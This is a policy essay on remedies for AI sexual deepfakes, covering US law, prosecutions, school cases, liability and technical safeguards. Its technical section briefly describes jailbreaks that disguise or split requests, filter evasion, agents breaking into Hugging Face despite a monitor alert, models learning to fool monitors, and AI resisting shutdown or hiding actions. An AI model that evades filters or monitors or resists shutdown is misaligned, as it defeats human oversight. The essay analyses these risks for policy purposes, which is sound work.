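Prosecution is the right answer to adults who post fake sexual pictures of many women, or who keep tormenting one woman after the police have told them to stop. It is a poor answer to schoolchildren, who make many of these pictures. In either case the picture may stay online, so victims also need a quick way to get it removed. Having to prove a guilty mind makes criminal libel hard to use against AI companies, but it is a smaller obstacle here because somebody asked for the picture and usually knows that the woman in it never agreed.

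### What the Take It Down Act punishes

The crimes in the Take It Down Act took effect in May 2025. They cover publishing, or threatening to publish, a real intimate picture or a "digital forgery", the Act's term for one that somebody has made or altered with AI or other software. The Congressional Research Service lists seven offences, with these maximum prison terms:

| Conduct | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
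|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real picture | 2 years | 3 years |
| Publishing a forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real picture | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

If the victim is a child, prosecutors don't have to prove a lack of consent, but they must prove that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody sexually. Federal law already punished the worst pictures of children much more heavily. The Justice Department's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* describes Austin Pittman, an Ohio man who distributed child pornography and used AI to turn pictures of real children into more of it. The Act leaves such material to the older laws, so its new offences matter most to adult victims.

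Making a fake and keeping it is not an offence under the Act. England and Wales went further in 2025, when Parliament made it a crime to create such a picture of an adult or to ask somebody else to create one. The American Act also does not define "publish", so it is unclear whether it covers sharing with a small audience. A court could decide that sending a picture to one person, or passing a phone around a school bus, is not publishing, and the rule of lenity would favour the defendant if the word is ambiguous.

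The criminal part of the Act will probably survive a free-speech challenge. The highest courts of six states have upheld similar laws covering real pictures, which also required a guilty mind and mostly exempted matters of public concern. In August 2026, as Cole reports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they show no real child. That ruling hardly affects the Act, which applies only to pictures of identifiable people.

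### The 48-hour rule

In 2023 a student at Aledo High School in Texas made fake nudes of nine girls there (Greeno, 2025). One of them was Elliston Berry, then 14. According to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the Act, her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, and the company acted only after he intervened. Prosecuting the boy could not have made Snapchat remove them.

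Since May 2026, some platforms have had to remove a sexual deepfake within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim or her representative. The duty applies to websites and apps that mainly host users' content and to sites that regularly publish such pictures without consent, but not to email or broadband providers. The request must be signed, identify where the picture appears and include a good-faith statement that the victim did not consent to its publication. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, which it usually finds by image matching.

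The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, enforces the takedown duty. A platform can owe $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, Newsroom America reported. Victims can use TakeItDown.ftc.gov to report a platform that misses the deadline, and the FTC explained the procedure in September in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No FTC lawsuit over the rule was publicly known by early December.

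The first lawsuit may depend on how the Act is worded. The criminal clauses name "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, but the removal clause names only the depictions, so a platform could argue that it need not remove fakes. The Congressional Research Service has a good answer to this, that the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. A platform could also argue that Section 230 still protects it from the FTC, because the Act does not mention Section 230. Congress could settle both questions with a short amendment.

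The rule also gives platforms a strong reason to remove lawful pictures. A platform that removes a picture in good faith is not liable, even if the picture was lawful. Suppose a lawful picture is worth $50 to the platform, and refusing a valid request costs it $53,088. It would then leave the picture up only if it thought the request had less than about a one in 1,000 chance of being valid. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no right to contest the removal and sets no penalty for false requests.

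The law professor Jess Miers accepts that the harm is serious and falls mainly on women, but in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* she calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". Her fear that powerful people will misuse it is reasonable. Indicator's *The real problem with the Take It Down Act* quotes President Trump telling Congress, before the bill passed, that he would use it himself.

### Prosecutions so far

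Federal prosecutors had charged at least three people under the Act by July 2026, according to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*. One, James Strahler, has been convicted and sentenced. The other two were awaiting trial in May, when prosecutors announced the charges. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Cornelius Shannon, 51, posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, which users viewed millions of times. It also alleges that Arturo Hernandez, 20, posted about 113 albums showing some 50 women. His alleged victims included women who were not famous, and Beck reports that he allegedly altered graduation pictures from a school yearbook.

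Prosecutors have also closed websites. In June the Justice Department seized CFake and SOCFake, the first sites it closed under the Act, and French police arrested a suspected administrator in Nice. French investigators found about 300,000 pictures and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the sites, according to TechSpot. In September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 sites that showed 1,200 people (Cole, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026). In October a third operation closed two sites that sold sexual pictures stolen from hacked accounts (Justice Department, *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites*, 2026).

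Closing a site helps far more victims than convicting a single user. It works even when the operator lives abroad, if an American court has power over the web address. But three defendants in about 14 months is very few compared with the 14,000 people on one pair of websites. The likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence, so a man who posts one fake of a former girlfriend has little reason to fear federal prosecution. Beck similarly concludes that the Act has proved useful against the most prolific offenders but may do little about isolated cases.

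Strahler's case is better evidence for prosecution than for the new offence. Local police arrested him in January 2025 for harassing a woman he had dated, and a court ordered him to leave her alone. He began again three months later, was arrested again, paid a $50,000 bond and carried on until the FBI arrested him in June. Only custody stopped him, after a court order and a minor charge had failed. But the forgery offence accounted for at most two years of his 15-year sentence. Prosecutors could have jailed him without the Act, because cyberstalking was already a serious federal crime.

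### The anti-carceral case

Some feminist scholars doubt that prison should be the main answer to sexual abuse. In 2007 the sociologist Elizabeth Bernstein coined the term "carceral feminism" for campaigns that rely on police and prisons to protect women. She argued that the movement against sex trafficking blamed individual bad men and neglected the poverty and migration rules that leave women open to exploitation.

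Aya Gruber, a law professor and former public defender, extended the argument in *The Feminist War on Crime* (2020). She argued that feminist campaigns for mandatory arrest and tougher sex-crime laws helped fill American prisons and often hurt the poor and minority women they were meant to protect. She urged feminists to stop treating criminal law as their first resort.

An experiment in Milwaukee gives this view some support. In the late 1980s, police there arrested some domestic violence suspects and only warned others, at random. Twenty-three years later, the criminologists Lawrence Sherman and Heather Harris found that victims were 64 per cent more likely to have died, from any cause, if the police had arrested their partner. For Black victims the figure was 98 per cent. Most of these women died of illness rather than violence, and nobody knows exactly why arrest made a difference. The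 result is a loose guide to deepfakes, because a woman seldom depends on the man who posts one. It fits best where the two share a household, a workplace or a school.

Canada made it a crime in 2015 to share real intimate pictures without consent, and in December 2025 its government proposed extending the crime to deepfakes. The Canadian criminologist Alexa Dodge has questioned how much criminal law can do. In 2019 she examined how judges justified sentences for the existing crime and found that they often described a nude picture as a permanent catastrophe for the woman in it. Dodge worried that such language strengthens the belief that nudity ruins a woman, a belief that gives the offender much of his power. She also reviewed CyberScan, a Nova Scotia government unit that helps victims without going to court, and reported that most people who contacted it wanted the picture gone and the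 behaviour to stop. A prosecution gets the picture removed only as a side effect, and often late.

Amy Hasinoff, a communication scholar at the University of Colorado Denver, doubts that courts can deal with sexual abuse well, given their record. RAINN, an American organisation that supports victims, estimates that of every 1,000 sexual assaults, about 310 are reported to the police and about 28 lead to a felony conviction. Deepfake prosecutions may succeed more often because the picture itself is evidence. But an anonymous poster is harder to identify than most people who commit sexual assault, because victims usually know their attacker.

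Hasinoff, Anna Gibson and Niloufar Salehi proposed in 2020 that platforms and communities borrow from restorative justice, which usually requires the offender to admit what he did first. If the victim agrees, a trained facilitator then brings them together, or carries messages between them, to settle what he must do to repair the harm. A man who made a fake could agree to delete it, name everyone he sent it to and pay for counselling. The list of recipients may help the victim more than a conviction, because she can use it to get the copies removed, and a defendant facing trial has good reason to withhold it.

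The method depends on the offender's cooperation. Strahler would probably have taken part enthusiastically, since he was already pretending to be a concerned friend. For offenders like him, anti-carceral writers have to rely on courts or on technical measures that make the abuse harder. Their argument is stronger as a case for which response should come first than as a case against criminalizing the conduct at all.

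### What FOSTA did to sex workers

People who oppose new criminal laws on online sexual content often cite the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, which Congress passed in 2018. Under FOSTA, people who run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution face up to ten years in prison. The law also narrowed the protection that Section 230 gives websites. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the vote, although most of them had nothing to do with trafficking.

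Sex workers had used such sites to find clients, check them in advance and share warnings. Hacking//Hustling, a group of sex workers and their allies, surveyed 98 people who worked online. About 72 per cent blamed FOSTA and the loss of the advertising site Backpage for making their income less secure, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group recruited through its own networks, so the sample probably leans towards people the change hurt. The FBI seized Backpage under older laws days before FOSTA took effect, so the effects of the seizure and the law are hard to separate.

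FOSTA achieved little against traffickers in return. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once. They had more success with racketeering and money laundering charges. Some sites had moved abroad, where the police found it harder to get evidence.

The Take It Down Act is better than FOSTA in one important respect, because its criminal offense applies to people who knowingly publish a particular picture, while FOSTA threatened the operators of whole websites, who responded by closing them. But the Act's removal duty creates a similar risk, since a cautious platform could ban nudity altogether or delete whatever anyone complains about. Adult performers are the most exposed, because their lawful work looks like what the law targets, and a hostile stranger could pose as the person in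 the picture to get it removed.

Cole has also pointed out that every deepfake involves at least two people, one of whom supplied the body. Under the Act, only somebody with a recognisable face, likeness or feature in the picture can demand its removal, so a performer whose face the software has replaced would need a visible tattoo or birthmark to qualify. Letting her demand removal without such a mark, as the other victim can, would be a simple improvement.

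### The case for prosecution

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, has done as much as anyone to make sharing intimate pictures without consent a crime. She and Danielle Citron made the case in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* in 2014, when only a few states had such laws. They argued that civil suits fail most victims, who cannot afford a lawyer and fear the publicity, and whose abusers often have no money to pay damages. A prosecutor costs the victim nothing, and a criminal record worries people who do not fear a civil judgment.

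Offenders' own accounts give some support to the last point. In 2017 the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative surveyed about 3,000 American adults, and roughly 160 admitted sharing somebody's intimate picture without consent. When asked what would have stopped them, they named criminal penalties among their most common answers. However, people are poor judges of what would have changed their past behaviour, and the question was about punishment that was certain, whereas the real risk is slight.

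Nearly 80 per cent of the same group said they had meant no harm. Franks has long argued that the crime should not depend on intent to harm, because many people share pictures for money, entertainment or status. The Take It Down Act partly adopts her position by letting prosecutors prove actual harm instead of intent. Her organisation welcomed the criminal ban but warned that platforms and officials could misuse the removal rules. It also objected to an exception for people who publish intimate pictures of themselves, which a man might invoke after posting a video of himself with a former girlfriend. A deepfake maker could try the same defence by putting himself in the picture.

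In 2009 Citron made a broader argument about online harassment of women. She compared it to domestic violence and sexual harassment at work, which many people regarded as trivial until the law took them seriously. On this view a criminal law is most useful early, before people see the conduct as normal, and it can change behaviour even if prosecutors seldom enforce it. The argument has some force for deepfakes. *We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this* (Wei, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that Americans strongly oppose making sexual deepfakes but are less opposed to looking for them or sharing them, so opinion on sharing may still be open to change. But a criminal law can change the attitudes only of people who hear about it, and a civil law or a school rule can change attitudes too.

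Franks and Gruber disagree more about ordinary offenders than about Strahler. Franks expects the threat of prison to stop ordinary offenders before they post anything, while Gruber expects the state to use the law mostly against people who are poor and easy to catch. With three known federal defendants, it is too early to test either prediction. The decision whether to prosecute matters most for offenders who are still at school.

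### When the offender is a classmate

Where police have counted known offenders, a large share are teenagers. South Korean police arrested 682 people over sexual deepfakes in 2024, and 548 of them were teenagers. About a hundred were under 14, too young for criminal punishment there. These figures partly reflect how easy schoolchildren are to trace, but they fit what American schools have seen.

In the United States, Wei and colleagues found press reports of students making such pictures at about ten middle and high schools by 2024. Some victims were only 12. Many of the schools suspended or expelled the boys responsible, but others did not know what to do. Officials at one school delayed calling the police because they were unsure whether the duty to report child abuse covered synthetic pictures. A superintendent elsewhere said the school could do little because the students had not made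 the pictures there.

Louisiana's law shows that a crime written for adults can fit children badly. Since 2023, knowingly making or possessing a sexual deepfake of a minor has carried five to 20 years in prison, and distributing one carries at least ten. Juvenile courts, which handle most younger offenders, have more freedom in sentencing. But in 2024 Louisiana began to treat 17-year-olds as adults in criminal cases, so a boy in his last year of school could face at least five years for making a deepfake of a 16-year-old classmate, or for keeping a copy that a friend sent him. Prosecutors may well refuse to bring such a charge, which would leave the school to improvise a response.

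A school's response can be worse than none. In 2025 a 13-year-old girl in Louisiana told her school that boys were sharing AI-generated nudes of her. When the adults failed to stop it, she hit a boy on the school bus whom she accused of showing one of the images, and the school expelled her. The sheriff's department later charged two boys. A severe law was already in force, but nobody at the school had found the pictures, which were on an app that deletes messages.

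Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu of Stanford University interviewed 52 people, including teachers, police officers and victims, for a 2025 report on such cases. They found that most schools were not teaching students about nudify apps or preparing staff for an incident. State legislators had mostly written their laws with adult strangers in mind and given little thought to child offenders. The researchers preferred counselling and education to punishment for most of these children.

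The 17 teachers whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2024 agreed on much of this. None knew of a case at their own school, but most expected the problem to grow. They suggested better ways for students to report abuse, more attention to consent in sex education, and clearer rules on technology. Most stressed that children may not understand the consequences of what they do. They disagreed about how to punish a student who makes a sexual deepfake, which the researchers relate to competing ideas of justice. The group was small, was mostly recruited through a website for paid survey work, and was answering a hypothetical question. Still, disagreement among experienced teachers about the right penalty is a reason for legislatures to hesitate before fixing a five-year minimum.

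Harsh treatment of young offenders can also harm them without making anyone safer. Elizabeth Letourneau, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, found that putting juveniles on South Carolina's sex offender register did not reduce their sexual reoffending. In a later study, she and her colleagues found that registered children were about four times as likely as similar unregistered children to have recently attempted suicide.

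There is better evidence for restorative meetings, though little of it concerns sexual offences. A 2013 review by Heather Strang and colleagues pooled ten randomised trials and found that face-to-face meetings modestly reduced reoffending and left victims more satisfied than the usual process did. The criminologist Kathleen Daly studied nearly 400 cases in South Australia in which young people were accused of sexual offences. Many of the cases that went to court ended with the charges withdrawn or dismissed, so the victim got no acknowledgement. A young person could go to a restorative conference only after admitting the offence, and usually had to do something in return.

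A boy who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate for the first time should therefore normally go through a restorative process, as long as the girl wants it and someone outside the school runs it, because a school has its own reasons to keep the matter quiet. The case should go to a juvenile court if he refuses to delete the picture, uses it to extort money or more pictures, or makes another fake. The platform should remove the picture in the meantime.

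### Suing the person who made the picture

A civil suit avoids prison and is the victim's decision, which should appeal to both supporters and opponents of prosecution. But the money can be hard to collect. The DEFIANCE Act would let the victim of a sexual deepfake claim a fixed $150,000, but if the defendant is a student with $2,000 in the bank, she can expect to collect only about $2,000 soon. Her lawyer will therefore want payment in advance.

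The bill would still cover two groups that the criminal law does not: people who make a fake and never publish it, and people who ask for one and receive it. A court order to delete the picture is useful even if the defendant has no money. A victim who does not know who the defendant is can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the website reveal the account holder's details, although someone who used a false name and masked his connection may stay hidden.

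A private claim can be harsh as well. Bankruptcy does not usually cancel a debt for wilful and malicious injury, so an 18-year-old could owe a $150,000 judgment for decades. Judges should have discretion to lower the fixed sum for young defendants.

### Suing the company that made the tool

Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, agree that suits against users usually fail because users are hard to identify and typically can't pay damages. Section 230 hinders suits against the platforms that spread the pictures. They would therefore hold developers of image-generating AI liable under the product liability rules for unsafe designs, since developers profit from the technology, know about the harm, and are best placed to limit it. A developer could avoid liability by building in safeguards against the easy, anonymous and untraceable creation of sexual deepfakes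 of identifiable people. Victims could claim either their losses or the developer's profits.

The economics favour this proposal. Suppose an app charges $5 for each fake nude, and each does $20,000 of harm. If only one victim in 1,000 wins full damages, each picture costs the company $20 on average, or four times what it earns. If damages drove the app out of business, society would lose nothing, since fake nudes of unwilling people have no lawful value. A company with a general image model, which earns most of its money from other uses, would find it cheaper to add a filter.

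These sums depend on victims finding a defendant who has money. Many owners of nudify sites hide their identities, and a developer who releases a downloadable model cannot later add safeguards to copies people already have. Toolmaker liability would therefore do most to improve large commercial products and least to stop a determined abuser like Strahler. It would still help many victims, because a schoolboy acting on impulse is likely to use whatever app he already has.

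In *Doe v. xAI*, filed in a federal court in California in 2026, pseudonymous plaintiffs allege that Grok turned ordinary photographs of them into sexual pictures, and they argue that the company released a defective product. To win, they will probably have to show that a safer design was feasible, and the filters on rival image generators are good evidence of that. The company can argue that the user's request caused the harm and that Section 230 protects it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues treat Section 230 as no obstacle to suing toolmakers, but the case law does not justify that much confidence.

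The same corporate group is advancing the rival theory that users should be held responsible for what they make. Beck reports that in July 2026, X sued a Grok user after the user was arrested in connection with the exploitation of minors. Such a suit may recover little money, but it supports the company's claim that the user is to blame. A court can hold both the company and the user responsible, because a manufacturer can be liable for leaving out an inexpensive safeguard even when someone commits a crime that the safeguard would have prevented.

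If broad liability made developers pay whenever a user got past a good filter, they might refuse to generate any picture of a real person, including satire and medical images. A design-defect test reduces that risk because liability depends on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Requiring traceability has a separate drawback, since companies would have to keep records of who made each picture, including lawful users.

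Public officials can apply similar pressure without waiting for a victim to sue. On 16 July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney wrote to Apple and Google demanding that they remove 13 nudify apps from their stores. Removing an app from both stores cuts it off from most phone users, although it can still operate as a website.

### Evidence on whether the harm is falling

Nobody has yet shown that criminal, civil or toolmaker liability reduces the number of sexual deepfakes. Even the trend is uncertain. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite a 464 per cent rise in deepfake pornography videos, but they date it from 2019 in one place and from 2022 to 2023 in another. Wei and colleagues cite a 550 per cent rise since 2019 in all deepfake videos online. Such counts cover videos that researchers can find on public websites, not pictures shared in a school group chat.

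South Korea is the nearest thing to a test of severe criminal law, because in 2024 it made even possessing or watching a sexual deepfake punishable by up to three years in prison. Police recorded about 1,200 cases that year and about 1,550 in the 12 months to October 2025. Tougher penalties did not quickly end the problem, but the increase does not prove that the law failed, since more victims may have come forward and the police were looking harder.

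The evidence is more direct for interventions that remove a service or a picture. San Francisco's lawsuit cut off Californians' access to ten nudify sites, and CFake, which had four million views a month, now shows a police notice. Nobody has published how many of those visitors moved to other sites. The FTC could produce useful figures more cheaply than any researcher by reporting how many victims complain about a missed removal deadline and how long their pictures stay up.

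## What can technical remedies do, and where do they fail?

Technical remedies work best when a company runs the AI system on its own computers and can recognise the harm in a request or an answer. The company can then prevent thousands of injuries without waiting for anyone to complain. Technical remedies fail against people who download a model and run it themselves. Errors in these remedies also hurt users who did nothing wrong. A company that faces no liability may also decide that technical remedies are not worth the money.

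### Training a model to refuse

After a model's main training, the developer trains it further to refuse certain requests. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that trick the model into harmful answers, and the developer trains it to refuse those too. Nearly all leading models go through this process, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts.

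Refusal suits harms that are obvious from the request, such as when a user asks for a nude picture of a named classmate. It adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer. It does little to prevent false statements, because they can come in answer to a proper request, such as whether a builder is honest. Hacking requests are also hard to judge, since a thief and a company testing its own defences may ask for the same code.

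People get around refusals by disguising a request or splitting it into parts that look harmless. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers can train only against tricks they have seen, so a new one works until somebody spots it. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards are improving, but every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. Computer Weekly reported that the institute's testers needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many different questions, in earlier models, but several hours in later ones.

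A technical safeguard that takes several hours to get around will put off a schoolboy but not a ransomware gang. Anyone who finds a way around it can also post the method online for people who would never have found it themselves.

### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is a separate program that reads what goes into a model, what comes out, or both, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives unusually full figures for filters aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version cut the success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards of Anthropic's model, Claude, from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. But it also raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless questions.

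The newer version needs much less computation because it checks exchanges in two stages. A simple test reads the signals inside the model as it writes, which the model computes anyway. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger filter, which reads the question and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on this system, reports that it uses one fortieth of the computation of the baseline filter and adds about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. In a month of real use, it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless questions. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness.

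These results come from a company testing its own product, on a subject where few honest users need the blocked answers. Security staff need to do much the same things as criminals, so a filter for hacking would probably either block more lawful work or miss more attacks. Evading filters can make the model perform worse, though. With some of the tricks that beat the older version, the model's score on a hard science test fell from 74 per cent to as low as 32 per cent.

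### Why an accurate filter can block mostly lawful pictures

Suppose users upload 10 million images to a website, and 1,000 of them are abusive. A filter blocks 99 per cent of the abusive images and 0.5 per cent of the rest. It therefore blocks 990 abusive images and about 50,000 lawful ones, so only about 2 per cent of the blocked images are abusive.

The filter's errors are rare, but lawful images outnumber abusive ones by almost 10,000 to one. The result depends heavily on how common abuse is and how often the filter raises a false alarm:

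| Abusive images in 10 million | Lawful images wrongly flagged | Abusive images caught | Lawful images blocked | Share of blocked images that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 990 | About 50,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 990 | About 5,000 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 990 | About 100 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 99,000 | 49,500 | 67% |

Catching the last 1 per cent of abusive images would hardly change the share in the first row, but cutting false alarms would change it a great deal. A filter also works better on a service where abuse is common. On a general photo site, most of the images it blocks will be legitimate, but on an app that many people use to make fake nudes, most will be fake nudes.

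A second check helps for the same reason. If a second filter with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes examined everything the first one blocked, about 980 abusive and 250 lawful images would remain blocked, so 80 per cent of the blocked images would be abusive. The real gain would be smaller, because two filters trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. A person could check the blocked images instead, but at ten seconds each, 51,000 images would take about 142 hours, and the reviewer would have to look at all the abusive ones.

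The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed an infection on his young son's body for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, the *New York Times* reported the following year. A company can reasonably hold back a doubtful picture after one automated flag, but a person should review the picture and hear from the user before the company closes an account.

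### Matching pictures already reported

Matching is much more accurate than filtering because the software only has to recognise a picture that somebody has already identified as abusive. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the best-known system, PhotoDNA, in 2009. It shrinks a picture to a standard size, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and turns the changes in brightness into a string of numbers. This digital fingerprint stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture or saves it in another format. A website compares each upload's fingerprint with a list of those from known child abuse images.

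In 2019 Farid told Congress that PhotoDNA wrongly matches about one image in 50 billion. At that rate, a site that checked 10 million lawful images would have about a one in 5,000 chance of a wrong match. Microsoft keeps the details confidential, so outsiders can't easily check the figure, but even a far worse rate would be acceptable.

StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL launched in 2021, uses digital fingerprints to find copies of intimate pictures of adults, including fakes. The victim's phone or computer makes the fingerprint, so she never has to send the picture to anybody. Participating companies then look for matches on their services. Microsoft reported that by the end of August 2024 it had acted on 268,899 images in Bing's search results. Matching helps platforms deal with the worst feature of this harm, which is that copies keep reappearing, and meet their duty to remove them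 within 48 hours.

Fingerprint matching can't stop a picture that nobody has reported. The victim needs a copy to make the fingerprint, and someone with an image generator can make another fake in seconds, with a new fingerprint. Heavy editing of a reported picture can also prevent a match. StopNCII covers only participating companies, so it misses most private group chats. Because the system is private, nobody sees the picture behind a fingerprint, and a stranger could submit a performer's lawful photograph. Platforms can limit that abuse by looking at the first match before removing the rest.

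### Limits on who may use a capability

When an AI ability is useful to a few people but dangerous if others have it, a developer can offer it only to users who prove who they are or work for an approved organisation. This suits hacking better than filtering requests does, because who is asking may be the only difference between a lawful request and a criminal one. A developer can also release a model in stages to larger and larger groups, checking for problems before each expansion.

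Access limits shut out people who can't prove their credentials, such as independent researchers and small firms in poor countries, and require users to hand over personal details. Criminals can get around the limits by stealing an approved account or paying to use one.

A technical limit has to fit the harm. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexual pictures made with Grok, X restricted the chatbot's image tool on its network to paying subscribers. A spokesman for the British prime minister objected that this turned making unlawful pictures into a premium service. Payment doesn't make a picture lawful, although a paying user is easier to trace.

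Governments can also impose access limits. In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, took this as proof that Washington lacked a proper procedure. He called export law a "blunt trade instrument" that offered no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with global effects.

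### Monitoring and shutdown

Monitoring suits AI agents because an agent usually takes many steps before it does any damage. Software can record those steps, compare them with what the user asked for, and stop the agent if they don't match. Companies can also confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated set of files and connections, but an agent that has to book flights or answer customers can't work in complete isolation.

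People are often the weak part of a technical remedy. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and staff let the test continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who review automated decisions tend to trust the system too much. Some decisions also come too fast for a person to check. Monitoring can also become less reliable if a developer trains a model on the monitor's scores, because the model may learn to produce records that look harmless.

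Turning a model off cuts off every user at once, including any hospitals that depend on it. A company therefore needs milder options, such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability or moving essential users to an older version.

### Blocked names

The cheapest way for a company to stop a chatbot repeating a falsehood about someone may be to prevent it from mentioning the person's name. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had stated that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed corporate wrongdoing. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By the middle of that year, ChatGPT stopped working whenever his name came up, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024).

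In November 2024 users noticed that "David Mayer" had the same effect. Hundreds or even thousands of people probably share that name, and none of them could easily use ChatGPT for anything that included it. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not use it to sort a class list. OpenAI removed the block and told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggested that the most likely reason was an elderly theatre historian, whom terrorist watch lists had once confused with a militant using the same name.

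The block on Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false accusation, but also from reporting that he had exposed the bribery. It didn't apply to OpenAI's service for outside software developers, so another company's product built on the same model could still have repeated the accusation. Masnick thinks such blocks may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats, but that they can't last. A better filter would block the particular accusation, as the Munich injunction required of Google, but not the name.

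### Removing information from a trained model

Software engineers can delete a customer's record from a database, but a model does not store its training data in separate records. Researchers have therefore developed methods called machine unlearning. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, describes the aim as making a model produce outputs as if it had never encountered the data chosen for removal, without retraining it from the start. One method, gradient ascent, roughly runs training in reverse on those data, so that the model becomes worse at reproducing them.

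Unlearning is suited to removing a leaked medical record or dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers have also used it to suppress an image model's ability to produce realistic nudes, though this prevents some lawful uses. But a little more training can often restore the ability, and a model that doesn't reveal a secret when asked directly may still reveal it when asked another way. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the field is still at an early stage and has basic problems defining removal and testing for it.

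Removing training data is a poor remedy for defamation. ChatGPT made up its accusation against Mark Walters, so there was no document to remove. Removing true facts about a person might even make the model more likely to invent things, since it would have less information about that person. Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, explained online how to use European law to make OpenAI delete its data about him. OpenAI seems to have responded by blocking his name.

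### Orders to change or delete a model

A court that orders a technical change has to describe it. American federal courts must state in reasonable detail what an injunction requires, and "make the model safe" would be too vague. The Munich court avoided the problem by listing the forbidden allegations and letting Google decide how to stop them. The order California seeks against OpenAI is harder to write because it concerns how the company tests its models, and someone will have to define adequate containment.

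The FTC has ordered companies to delete models built on wrongly obtained data. Everalbum misled users of its photo app about face recognition and used some of their pictures to develop face-recognition software. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the software as well as the pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to pay $1.5 million and delete any algorithms built from data its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

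Ordering a company to delete both the data and the product it built from them deters better than ordering it to delete only the data, which would let it keep the product. This remedy also became more useful to the FTC in April 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could no longer use its main route to recover money from wrongdoers in federal court.

Deleting a model can be a penalty far out of proportion to the harm, however. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on a model and wrongly includes a set of private messages, which does $1 million of harm, and regulators would discover this one time in ten. On Shavell's formula the right penalty is $10 million, but deletion would cost the company 30 times as much, and millions of users would lose a product that does them no harm. It would be better to make the company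 pay and leave the messages out of its next model, unless the current one reveals them. Deletion is too weak against a nudify app built on a free model, because the operator can download the same model again.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the government order the shutdown of AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million of computing power, at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off all its users or suspend particular accounts, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

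The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after an incident has happened, and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The incident could be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage, interference with an instruction to shut down, an AI system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or a loss of control. The order must be proportionate, so it could slow a system down rather than stop it.

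A company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day, and other violations carry up to $2 million a day. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, $20 million is about 15 days' income from the system, so disobedience would soon ruin it. A much larger company might pay for a while instead of obeying. The bill contains no prison term.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

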